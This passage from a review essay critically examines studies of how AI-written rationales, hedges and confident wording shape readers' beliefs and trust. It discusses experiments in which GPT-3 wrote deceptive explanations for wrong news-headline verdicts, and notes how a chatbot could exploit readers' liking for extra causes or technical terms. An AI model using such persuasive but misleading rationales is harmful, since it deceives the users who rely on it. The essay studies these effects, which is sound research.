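Regression to the mean could explain much of b. An average of five ratings depends partly on luck, so an answer with a very high score probably had some generous raters and would score lower with five new ones. This makes b negative even if the rationales have no effect. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the 2024 study, where raters' agreement on Social IQa was 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If that is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of an average of five is 5 × 0.46 / (1 + 4 × 0.46) = 0.81, and luck accounts for the other 19 per cent of the variance. Correct answers vary less than answers in general, so luck makes up a larger share of their variance, about 38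 per cent. Luck alone would give a b of about −0.38 for correct answers, most of the reported −0.46, and about −0.26 for wrong answers, roughly half of the reported −0.55.

Regression to the mean does not explain why the average score fell for correct answers and rose for wrong ones. It affects items selected for their high or low scores. Here the benchmarks' labels determined which answers counted as correct, and chance variation in individual scores mostly cancels out over 50 answers.

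A more serious problem is that the ratings without a rationale came from different people at a different time. On Social IQa, correct answers scored 1.77 points higher than wrong ones without a rationale. That gap was 1.03 points with a supporting rationale, 0.87 with an opposing one and 0.97 with both. It also narrowed in all three conditions on CommonsenseQA. If the later participants avoided the ends of the scale, the gap would narrow whatever the rationale, and ratings of correct answers could fall even with a supporting one. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap also narrowed for the language models, and the same models rated all four conditions. But the models' ratings of correct answers rose with supporting rationales, so they do not corroborate the drop in human ratings. Having a new group of people rate the answers without a rationale would help to show how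 much the change of participants mattered.

Comparing the ratings given with supporting and opposing rationales avoids this problem, since both sets come from the later study. On Social IQa, the difference was 1.12 points for correct answers and 0.96 for wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, it was 0.63 and 0.90. AI rationales clearly influenced ratings of both plausible and implausible answers, but by this measure prior plausibility did not consistently change the size of the effect. The supporting and opposing rationales gave different reasons, so the study is better evidence about the effect of arguments than about the effect of wording.

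### Conviction and confident wording

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, November 2025) came closer to testing wording alone. In the experiment, 304 American adults each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions before and after reading an AI response to each, using a slider from 0 to 100 that excluded 50. A language model had written each response in a neutral tone, then rewritten it with hedges such as "might" or with assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly". The responses were always correct about the facts, and they opposed the participant's opinion half of the time.

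The researchers measured belief shift, which is how many points a person moves towards the AI's position, and belief switch, which is a move to the other side of 50. If the AI says a claim is true, someone who goes from 30 to 60 has shifted by 30 points and switched, while someone who goes from 70 to 90 has shifted by 20 points without switching.

The average shift was 10.6 points with hedged wording, 15.6 with neutral wording and 13.2 with assertive wording. Compared with hedged wording, neutral wording roughly doubled the odds of a switch, while assertive wording had no detectable effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that overconfidence discourages people from reversing their position. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing assertive with neutral wording, but they report only tests of each against hedged wording. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the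 other do not show that the two differ.

People who were more certain at first shifted less and switched less often. People who thought the AI agreed with them shifted about 25 points less than those who thought it disagreed. Both results are partly due to where people started on the scale. Someone at 80 out of 100 who agrees with the AI can move at most 20 points towards it, but someone at 20 who disagrees can move 80. A person who starts at 95 has to move more than 45 points to switch, while a person who starts at 55 has to move just over 5. These results don't show that people with firm beliefs give less weight to what an AI writes.

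Wu and colleagues also report that wording had a larger effect on people whose first answer was within 25 points of the middle. The evidence for this possible interaction between wording and prior belief is a graph, and their statistical model has no term for it, so the result is best treated as a hypothesis for another experiment.

Some apparent resistance was misunderstanding. Participants misidentified the AI's side in 9.8 per cent of cases, more often when they had been unsure at first. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3 per cent of cases, but away from the position they thought it held in only 12.2 per cent. They shifted further on facts (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9 points). This may be because they consider AI more authoritative on facts, but the AI's factual answers were also all correct, so participants may have recognised some of them as true.

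### Experts and lay readers

A reader can hold a firm belief about a subject without knowing much about it. Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared 9 AI experts with 11 laypeople in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. Each dialogue was about a program's prediction about a loan or a person's risk of diabetes. Participants rated a stiff, pre-written template answer to a user's question and a more fluent answer from a GPT model, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

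| Judgement | Experts: template | Experts: GPT | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts found the GPT answers more plausible but less accurate than the templates. Laypeople rated them higher on both, but the difference in accuracy was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.42), so these ratings don't show that lay readers took fluency for accuracy. The clearest errors were in explanations of how much each input had contributed to a prediction, where the model sometimes misread the direction shown in a chart. Experts rated the accuracy of these explanations at 2.35, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Laypeople also rated them as less accurate than the templates, at 3.29 compared with 3.91, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

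Even the experts' accuracy ratings should be treated with caution. Agreement on accuracy was close to zero in both groups, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three raters who agreed most. The experts also knew about AI but not necessarily about lending or diabetes, so their ratings are evidence of how people who understand such explanations judge them. A doctor might notice different mistakes. Other studies record participants' experience with the task itself, such as familiarity with competitive exam problems in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

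### Causal information in familiar domains

New causal information can also be less useful to people who are already familiar with a subject. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new college student could best avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 88.8 per cent chose the intended answer, a healthy diet. Only 82.7 per cent chose it after reading a short text about the causes of weight gain, and 80.1 per cent after seeing the same information as a diagram. People who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than those who said it had not affected their answer.

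In a second experiment, about managing type 2 diabetes, a causal diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9 to 86.6 per cent among people who did not have the disease. Among people who had it, the share fell from 61.5 to 50.0 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information makes experienced people's decisions worse, but the group with diabetes had only 23 people. Neither that group's drop in accuracy nor the interaction between experience and information (p = 0.09) was statistically significant.

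The contrast between the two topics is better supported. In a third experiment with new participants, the diagram again lowered accuracy on weight, from 89.1 to 77.4 per cent, and raised it on diabetes among people without the disease, from 66.9 to 86.6 per cent. It also reduced the share of people who were very confident about weight and increased it for diabetes. However, the questions differed in more than familiarity. Almost nine in ten people already answered the weight question correctly, which left little room for improvement. The weight diagram also covered several causes, and may have led some people to choose a less effective option, such as a weekend walk.

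Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, found a similar drop in accuracy with 337 people and four questions on health and personal finance. Accuracy was 61.6 per cent without information, 53.5 per cent with causal text and 50.1 per cent with a diagram. Participants also described how the information compared with their beliefs. Among those who read the text, a partial match was associated with worse decisions and a complete mismatch with better ones. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine new information with beliefs that overlap with it, but can set aside information that contradicts what they think. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not assign participants to hold matching or mismatching beliefs, or check what they knew.

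Both sets of experiments used human-written information and measured decisions instead of ratings. A causal rationale from a chatbot could have the same drawback for a user who knows the subject, but nobody has shown this. If it did, the user's rating might not reveal the problem, since the people who found the weight diagram helpful did not choose better.

### Beliefs about the explainer

Readers have prior beliefs about the source of an explanation as well as its subject. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) studied this with short dialogues between people. In one, a speaker, Dave, claims that the Black Death ended mostly through quarantines. Dave is either a high school student or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. In half of the versions, he also explains that people stayed away from infected individuals, rats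 and fleas. In the largest of five experiments, 959 people read five such dialogues and rated their confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.

| Speaker | Claim only | Claim and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 49.0 | 60.25 | 11.25 |
| Expert | 64.8 | 70.0 | 5.2 |

An explanation helped the novice about twice as much as the expert (p = 0.003 for the interaction). The expert's higher starting point accounts for only part of this difference, since the novice's explanation closed 22 per cent of the gap between the starting point and 100, while the expert's closed 15 per cent.

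An explanation may work partly by making the speaker seem more reliable. In a smaller experiment, people who read an explanation rated the speaker's reliability at 62.7 on average, compared with 52.5 among people who read only the claim. A speaker can also seem more reliable when the claim matches what the reader already believes. Of the 30 people who rated speakers without an explanation, 11 wrote that a claim about vaccines matched what they already knew, and they rated that speaker's reliability at 86 on average. Tešić and Hahn did not measure prior knowledge directly, but their participants' comments suggest that explanations add less when people already accept the claim.

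If this carries over to AI, a rationale would help most when users doubt the system. It may not carry over, though, because a person's ability to explain a claim is some evidence that they know the subject, since people who don't often have nothing to say. An AI's ability to produce an explanation is much weaker evidence that its answer is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 200 answers. Users who know this should give an AI less credit for a rationale than Tešić and Hahn's participants gave Dave.

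### Bogus explanations of Eurovision songs

Sometimes people keep their own opinion whatever the explanation says. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which were right half the time, and could change their guesses. Half of the participants also read an explanation of each prediction. To produce these explanations, which they call bogus, the researchers picked a random section of the lyrics and had ChatGPT present it as the reason for the prediction.

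When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its prediction only 8 per cent of the time on average. People who saw explanations gave the AI higher trust scores (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but the difference was not significant and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. None pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the AI supposedly had no access to, such as the singer's delivery.

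Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may have become attached to their guesses because they had to commit to them before seeing the AI's. That cannot be the only reason, because participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment also committed first, yet they switched sides in about half of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The Eurovision participants had heard part of each song, while the AI supposedly had only the artist, country and lyrics, so they had good reason to prefer their own judgement. With so few switches in either group, the experiment was unlikely to detect a moderate effect of the explanations. It also recorded only whether people changed their guess, not whether an explanation made them less sure of it.

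## The kind, length and logic of the reasons given

The reactions to the bogus Eurovision explanations suggest that readers may judge a rationale largely by easily seen features, such as the kind of reason it gives, how long it is and how technical it sounds, and much less by whether the reason supports the answer. Adding a cause or giving a different reason changes an explanation's content as well as its wording. Most of the evidence comes from explanations that people wrote. The main exception is an experiment with news headlines, in which OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the explanations.

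### Mechanism, purpose and what would have happened otherwise

Suppose a self-driving car stops at a crossing. An explanation by mechanism cites what led to the stop: "The car stopped because two pedestrians stepped onto the crossing." An explanation by purpose, which philosophers call teleological, cites a goal: "The car stopped in order to let two pedestrians cross safely." A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened otherwise: "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." A chatbot could explain a web search in the same three ways: it searched because the question mentioned this week's prices, it searched in order to find current prices, or it would have answered without searching if the question had been about last century's prices.

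Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, compared three kinds of explanation in two linked studies. In the first, 54 people in the United States each watched 7 of 14 short traffic animations and wrote about what a blue car did. In separate prompts, the researchers asked why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), how it was influenced to take them (mechanism), and what changes to the scenario would make it act differently (counterfactual). In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations. Their ratings of how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

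Explanations written for the purpose and mechanism prompts both scored higher than those written for the counterfactual prompt (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 respectively), so purpose had no advantage over mechanism here. The paper's emphasis on purpose is based on another analysis, in which raters judged how far each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This rating predicted quality ratings better than any other feature they rated, including references to other road users and to the road layout or traffic laws. But the same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher on everything.

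The effect on trust was weak. Raters said whether each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car, and the coefficients for purpose and mechanism were both 0.04. For purpose, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.09, so purpose may have had no effect.

Counterfactual explanations may have been at a disadvantage because their writers were asked to describe a different scenario, not to explain what happened. One wrote, "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking." This is a poor explanation of why the car stopped, and raters gave it 2.13 out of 5. The writers also knew where the car was heading and the raters did not, so raters could learn something new from a purpose explanation. The kinds of explanation also overlapped, with 73 per cent of the explanations containing at least two kinds.

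Celar and Byrne found the opposite with their alcohol app, where people preferred counterfactuals to "because" sentences. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest the results differ because people see a car in traffic, but not a simple rule, as an agent with goals. That is plausible, but the counterfactuals also differed in how informative they were. "If he had drunk three units" helps a reader work out the app's cutoff, whereas "if there had been no pedestrians" adds little for someone who has just watched the video.

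If people do prefer purpose explanations for anything that seems to pursue goals, they should also prefer them for AI agents that search, plan and use tools. The driving study offers less support for this than it first appears to, because it did not compare raters with different beliefs about the driver. The questions in the second study called the car self-driving for every rater. Only the writers were given different information. Half learned that the car was self-driving and half read only about "a car", which made no detectable difference to the ratings (p = 0.44). Gyevnar and colleagues take this to mean that people accept talk of purposes as readily for machines as for human drivers.

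The cars were also animations with no driving program behind them, so the ratings cannot show whether people prefer faithful explanations. With a real system, an explanation such as "the car wanted to protect the pedestrians" could be appealing but false. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could use such wording after a crash to draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

### Length and the number of causes

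In the driving study, participants gave higher quality ratings to explanations that were longer or mentioned more causes. But counterfactual explanations scored lowest, even though they were the longest on average, at about 25 words.

Psychologists had already seen a similar pattern in everyday explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer each other's questions in simple terms. They had 235 people rate 24 explanations about history, public health, law and social policy. Longer explanations got better ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and so did those with more separate root causes, meaning causes that the explanation did not trace back any further (0.64). Length no longer predicted the ratings once the researchers allowed for how well written people found each explanation, so it may have mattered mainly as a sign of a capable writer.

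In a follow-up experiment, the same psychologists wrote two explanations with different causes for each of six questions, and a third that joined the two. One question was why China's population kept growing despite the one-child policy. One explanation cited exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families, and the other cited longer lives and wealthy couples who could afford the fines. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the joined explanations higher on average than the single ones. But the joined explanation rated significantly higher than the better of the two single ones for only three of the six questions. It was also about twice as long, so the experiment can't show whether people preferred more causes or more text.

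These results seem to contradict earlier experiments in which people preferred explanations with fewer causes, but the tasks differed. In the earlier experiments, people had to work out what had caused something, as a doctor does when deciding whether a patient has one disease or two. The Reddit raters judged how good an existing explanation was.

The answers can differ because adding a cause makes an explanation less likely to be right, but makes the effect less surprising if the explanation is right. Suppose that cause A has a 30 per cent chance of being present and cause B, independently, a 20 per cent chance. The chance that both are present is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so an explanation that needs both is less likely to be true than one that needs only one. Now suppose that a reader accepts that both are present. If A alone would produce the effect 50 per cent of the time and B alone 40 per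 cent, the two together produce it with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7.

Someone making a diagnosis should care about the 0.06, but a reader who takes the causes on trust may respond to the 0.7. In a well-known experiment that found a preference for simplicity, participants learned that each cause always produced its effect, so a second cause could not make the effect any more likely. The Reddit study proposed this way of reconciling the findings but did not test its main prediction, that people stop preferring extra causes when those causes leave the effect no more likely.

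Their participants did seem to trust the causes they were given. The explanation based on longer lives in China relied on a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

A chatbot could easily exploit this preference by adding to the walking rationale that a walk also aids digestion, lowers stress and keeps people away from screens. Each addition might raise the rating, but it would also be another claim that could be false. Extra causes can help, however, when any one of them would be enough to support the answer, because the answer can still hold if the others are false. With the figures above, the chance that at least one of A and B is present is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, which is higher than for either alone.

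### Irrelevant detail

Adding material to an explanation can raise its ratings even when the material explains nothing. The best-known case is the "seductive allure" of neuroscience, in which people without advanced training prefer explanations of psychological findings that mention the brain, even if the brain is irrelevant to the argument. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes the original experiment, which Weisberg and other colleagues published in 2008. Participants read either a good explanation or a circular one, with or without neuroscience jargon. The jargon only restated parts of the explanation in brain terms. For example, where the plain version mentioned how people process faces, the jargon version named the brain area that responds to faces. Experts in neuroscience confirmed that the jargon did not help explain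 the findings.

Participants rated the circular explanations below the good ones, but neuroscience jargon still raised their ratings, especially of the circular explanations. Other researchers have replicated the finding with both the original design and different ones, though Weisberg and colleagues also cite work in which neuroscience had no such effect.

The effect isn't limited to neuroscience. In a later experiment by the same three researchers, people rated explanations from six sciences. Some of the explanations included irrelevant terms from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The terms raised ratings across the sciences, though somewhat more when they brought neuroscience into psychology. But when Weisberg and colleagues asked 82 people which methods would help to investigate various phenomena, people generally chose methods from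 the same science or the next more basic one, rather than from the most basic science available.

All of these explanations came from people. A version for the walking rationale would be "Walking helps because the brain's sleep circuits respond to evening exercise." This restates the survey's finding and adds only a mention of the brain. A reader who cannot judge the science might still take the technical terms as a sign that the writer knows the subject. But such terms, like the ability to explain at all, are weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from a language model than when they come from a person.

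### Explanations that give no usable reason

Some explanations give no reason beyond what the reader already knows. Psychologists call them placebic, and the idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. An experimenter asked people at a copying machine for permission to go first. Some people heard a real reason, some heard none, and some heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies". People tended to accept the empty reason when the favour was small, but not when it was large. Langer and colleagues proposed that people look closely at a reason only when something prompts them to.

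Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested empty explanations in an online chess lesson. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles about forks and pins, two ways of attacking an opponent's pieces, and then took a test of five more. After a wrong move in practice, a program recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another read a usable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations, but participants saw them presented as messages from an AI agent.

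In the final survey, which 96 people completed, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.85) or with the practice (p = 0.50), or in how much explanatory power they saw in the agent's explanations (p = 0.21). But people who had read usable explanations did better on the test than people who had read empty ones (p = 0.02). Each puzzle was scored as 1 / √(moves × seconds). The group with usable explanations averaged 0.129, the score for solving a puzzle in 2 moves and 30 seconds. The group with empty ones averaged 0.102, which corresponds to 2 moves and 48 seconds.

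Shymanski and colleagues conclude that users are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation that seems relevant, but their survey is too small to show this. With just over 30 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly large difference (d of about 0.7) but could easily have missed a medium one. The test also excludes 163 of the 371 puzzle attempts, because people had not finished them, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes.

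The same researchers ran a better test in Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lifetimes. In one case, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The usable one was that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later, for higher monthly payments.

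| Explanation in practice | Chess: test score (higher is better) | Pensions: test error in years (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Usable | 0.129 | 2.52 |

In both studies, usable explanations led to significantly better results than empty ones. The pension study also used an equivalence test to check whether the difference in satisfaction with the agent was small enough to ignore. Satisfaction differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between empty and usable explanations (p = 0.048). This is direct evidence that satisfaction scores can fail to reflect a difference that matters to the user.

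However, two of the three statements behind that score were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and only one was about its explanations. On statements about whether the explanations had given useful insight, people rated the usable ones higher by 0.3 standard deviations. This difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the researchers also could not show that the ratings were equivalent. People may have been able to tell the explanations apart when the statements drew their attention to them.

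Neither study found that empty explanations satisfied people more than no explanation, though the copying-machine experiment suggests they should. Evidence from other AI systems is mixed, according to Shymanski and colleagues' review of earlier work. Empty explanations raised trust in a food recommendation system as much as real ones did, and in another study they made people agree more often with an AI classifier. But in an experiment by Bingjie Liu, they increased trust only when they seemed to come from a person rather than a machine.

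### Invalid explanations of news headlines

The chess explanation "This move is the most advantageous" is true but useless, and a beginner has no way to find fault with it. In a logically invalid explanation, the conclusion would not follow even if the reason were true, and a careful reader can notice this without knowing the subject.

Two papers describe what happened when AI explanations of news headlines had this flaw: *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) and *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). They report the same experiment with different samples. The 2024 paper includes 589 people who rated news headlines and 610 who rated trivia, but it gives the total as 1,192 instead of 1,199 and does not explain the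 difference. The 2025 paper concentrates on the 589 headline raters. Both papers report the same result on logical validity, which comes only from the headlines, because validity had no significant effect for trivia.

Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Among participants who rated headlines, 289 saw only the verdicts and 300 also saw explanations. The researchers supplied each verdict, then had GPT-3 generate a post-hoc explanation by completing a sentence such as "This is TRUE because". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". To support the wrong verdict that this was true, GPT-3 wrote that the organisation would launch a bus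 tour for a different campaign. The researchers classed this explanation as invalid because a bus tour would not make the headline true.

The regression coefficients imply the following average ratings after people saw the AI's verdict.

| Headline | AI verdict | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Correct | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | Correct | 3.62 | 3.77 |
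| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict moved ratings a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. The verdicts themselves had a much larger effect, but when wrong verdicts came with explanations, people found the false headlines more believable than the true ones. For true headlines, the explanation lowered ratings from 2.61 to 2.36, a fall of 0.25 points. The papers give this fall as 0.72 points, but that figure is the coefficient for an interaction.

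Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. They measured persuasion by how far people changed their ratings. As in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who already agreed with the AI had little room to move towards it. Such agreement was probably more common when the AI's verdict was correct, so the comparison is biased towards finding deception more persuasive.

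On false headlines with wrong verdicts, the average rating was 2.58 when the explanation was valid and 2.35 when it was invalid. The reported coefficient is larger, at −0.35 (p = 0.02), because it also includes a small difference in the opposite direction after correct verdicts. One sentence in the 2024 version describes the effect of invalid explanations as an increase in belief, but the section heading and the coefficient indicate a decrease, and the 2025 version corrects the sentence. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46).

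People who saw explanations for wrong verdicts on false headlines gave an average rating of 2.64, which cannot be the combined average of two sets of ratings that averaged 2.58 and 2.35. The analysis of validity must therefore include people who saw only verdicts, although both versions state that it does not. The 2025 table indeed lists all 589 participants, about half of whom read no explanations and so could not have reacted to their logic.

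The headlines themselves could account for some of the difference. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. The invalid ones were for "Abort-a-Palooza" and a fabricated story that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, among others. One of the valid ones was for the false claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. If the headlines with invalid explanations were already harder to believe, they would have received lower ratings regardless of the explanations.

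Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the missing link between reason and verdict. If so, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking should have been harder to mislead, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this. A further analysis in the 2024 version gives the idea some support. GPT-4 estimated how likely the public was to think the claims in each deceptive explanation supported the verdict. Higher estimates were associated with more belief in false headlines and less belief in true ones, whereas estimates of how true the claims would seem had no detectable association with belief. This analysis, too, compares explanations of different headlines.

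The 2024 version also has some evidence on the length of AI-written explanations. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, each extra word in its explanation was associated with 0.03 points more belief in the headline, or about 0.6 points for 20 extra words. Longer explanations were therefore less successful at misleading people. For false headlines, length had no detectable effect. Longer explanations may get better ratings for quality, as they did in the driving study, without being better at changing what people believe.

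The result on validity doesn't contradict the chess and pension studies, since a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still not believe its conclusion. But as evidence that readers catch bad logic in AI rationales, it is much weaker than its p-value implies. A fairer test would give some readers a valid explanation and others an invalid one for the same headline, and analyse only the people who saw explanations.

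## Confidence and persuasive tone

A reader who misses a gap in a rationale's logic can still notice how sure it sounds. Hedges such as "might" or "it seems" weaken a claim, and words such as "definitely" or "clearly" strengthen it. A model can also state its certainty in words ("I am fairly sure") or as a number ("90 per cent"). Even a plain statement conveys some confidence, because people usually mention serious doubts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that chatbots don't normally show the probabilities computed inside the model, so users must rely on the wording.

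### Calibrated and uncalibrated wording

Confident wording helps a reader only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Predictions are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that those made with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It begins each answer with "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Readers take the first to mean a 90 per cent chance of being right and the second to mean 30 per cent. A reader accepts every "I am sure" answer and rejects the rest.

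| Wording | "Sure" answers that are right | "Not sure" answers that are right | Calibration error | AUC | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches accuracy | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.81 | 5 of 40 | 80 |
| Unrelated to accuracy | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Always "sure" | 60 of 100 | None given | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40 of 40 | 60 |

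The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averaged over all the answers. In the second row it is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.6| = 0.30. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

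Random hedging cuts the false acceptance rate from 100 per cent with no hedging to 50 per cent. But the reader makes fewer correct judgements overall, because the misplaced hedges also make them reject 30 right answers. Good calibration isn't enough either. If the chatbot said it was "60 per cent sure" of all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero, but the reader couldn't tell which 40 to reject.

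The confidence wording that real systems use can indicate how likely they are to be right. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), claims from a system built on a Qwen model were right 79.9 per cent of the time when it used words such as "confident" or "certainly", 41.7 per cent with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3 per cent with "not sure" or "possibly". However, 67 per cent of its answers had no such wording, and those were right 58.7 per cent of the time.

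Hedges are also scarce when nobody asks for them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones, so hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUC 0.56). Just 2.1 per cent of the wrong answers contained emphatic words such as "definitely", and most were plain or mildly qualified statements.

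The researchers also removed essential information from the questions, so that one became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models answered these anyway, they were wrong more often (52.0 per cent, against 39.1 per cent for the complete questions), but they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often. An instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, and full rationales leave more room for it than short answers do.

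Even a well-placed hedge can mislead if the reader interprets it differently from the model. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models interpret hedges as meaning higher probabilities than people do. If models also choose their words on that scale, people will read more doubt into their hedges than the models' own estimates justify. Hedging also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 59 per cent of GPT-4o's certainty markers in Japanese weakened a claim, while 80 per cent of those in Mandarin strengthened one.

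### One sentence of certainty or doubt

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a single sentence at the end of an AI rationale. The researchers showed 68 people a chatbot's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, with step-by-step rationales. Some rationales ended with a statement of certainty, such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with a statement of doubt, and some with neither. Half of the rationales contained a planted error. Each person saw all six combinations once. One group of participants saw the rationale immediately, another saw it after a short delay, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

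| Measure | Doubt | No statement | Certainty | Flawed rationale | Correct rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.97 | 4.14 | 3.81 | 4.09 |
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.64 | 3.87 |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.31 | 5.59 | 5.96 | 5.47 | 5.77 |
| Accepted the answer | 84% | 91% | 96% | 86% | 94% |

Both certainty and correctness had significant effects on all four measures. Replacing the statement of doubt with one of certainty raised trust in the information by 0.39 points (d ≈ 0.4), while removing the error from the reasoning raised it by 0.28.

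The effect of certainty is reasonably well supported. Each of the 68 participants saw every version, which gave the experiment about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of a third of a standard deviation. The effect may be larger than in ordinary use, because participants could compare a confident rationale with a doubtful one they had just read. They were also an unusual group, since all had a university degree and 60 per cent described themselves as very or extremely familiar with AI.

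The sample is much too small to show that the display format makes no difference. The comparison was between groups of 22 or 23 people, which gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was large (d of about 0.85). Sun and colleagues also warn that confident wording can make weak reasoning more persuasive, but they report only the separate effects of certainty and correctness, not their interaction. They state that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale would, but their study had no group without rationales.

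The experiment's acceptance figures can't provide a false acceptance rate. In the published example, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, even when the rationale wrongly places the city in California. If the other answers were also right, participants should have accepted all of them, and the statement of doubt made their decisions worse.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

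In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o-mini on trivia. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to the statement that its answer was true. The model then wrote an explanation for the answer it had already given, and readers estimated the chance that the answer was right. Across the two main experiments, 301 Americans each judged 40 answers.

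| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

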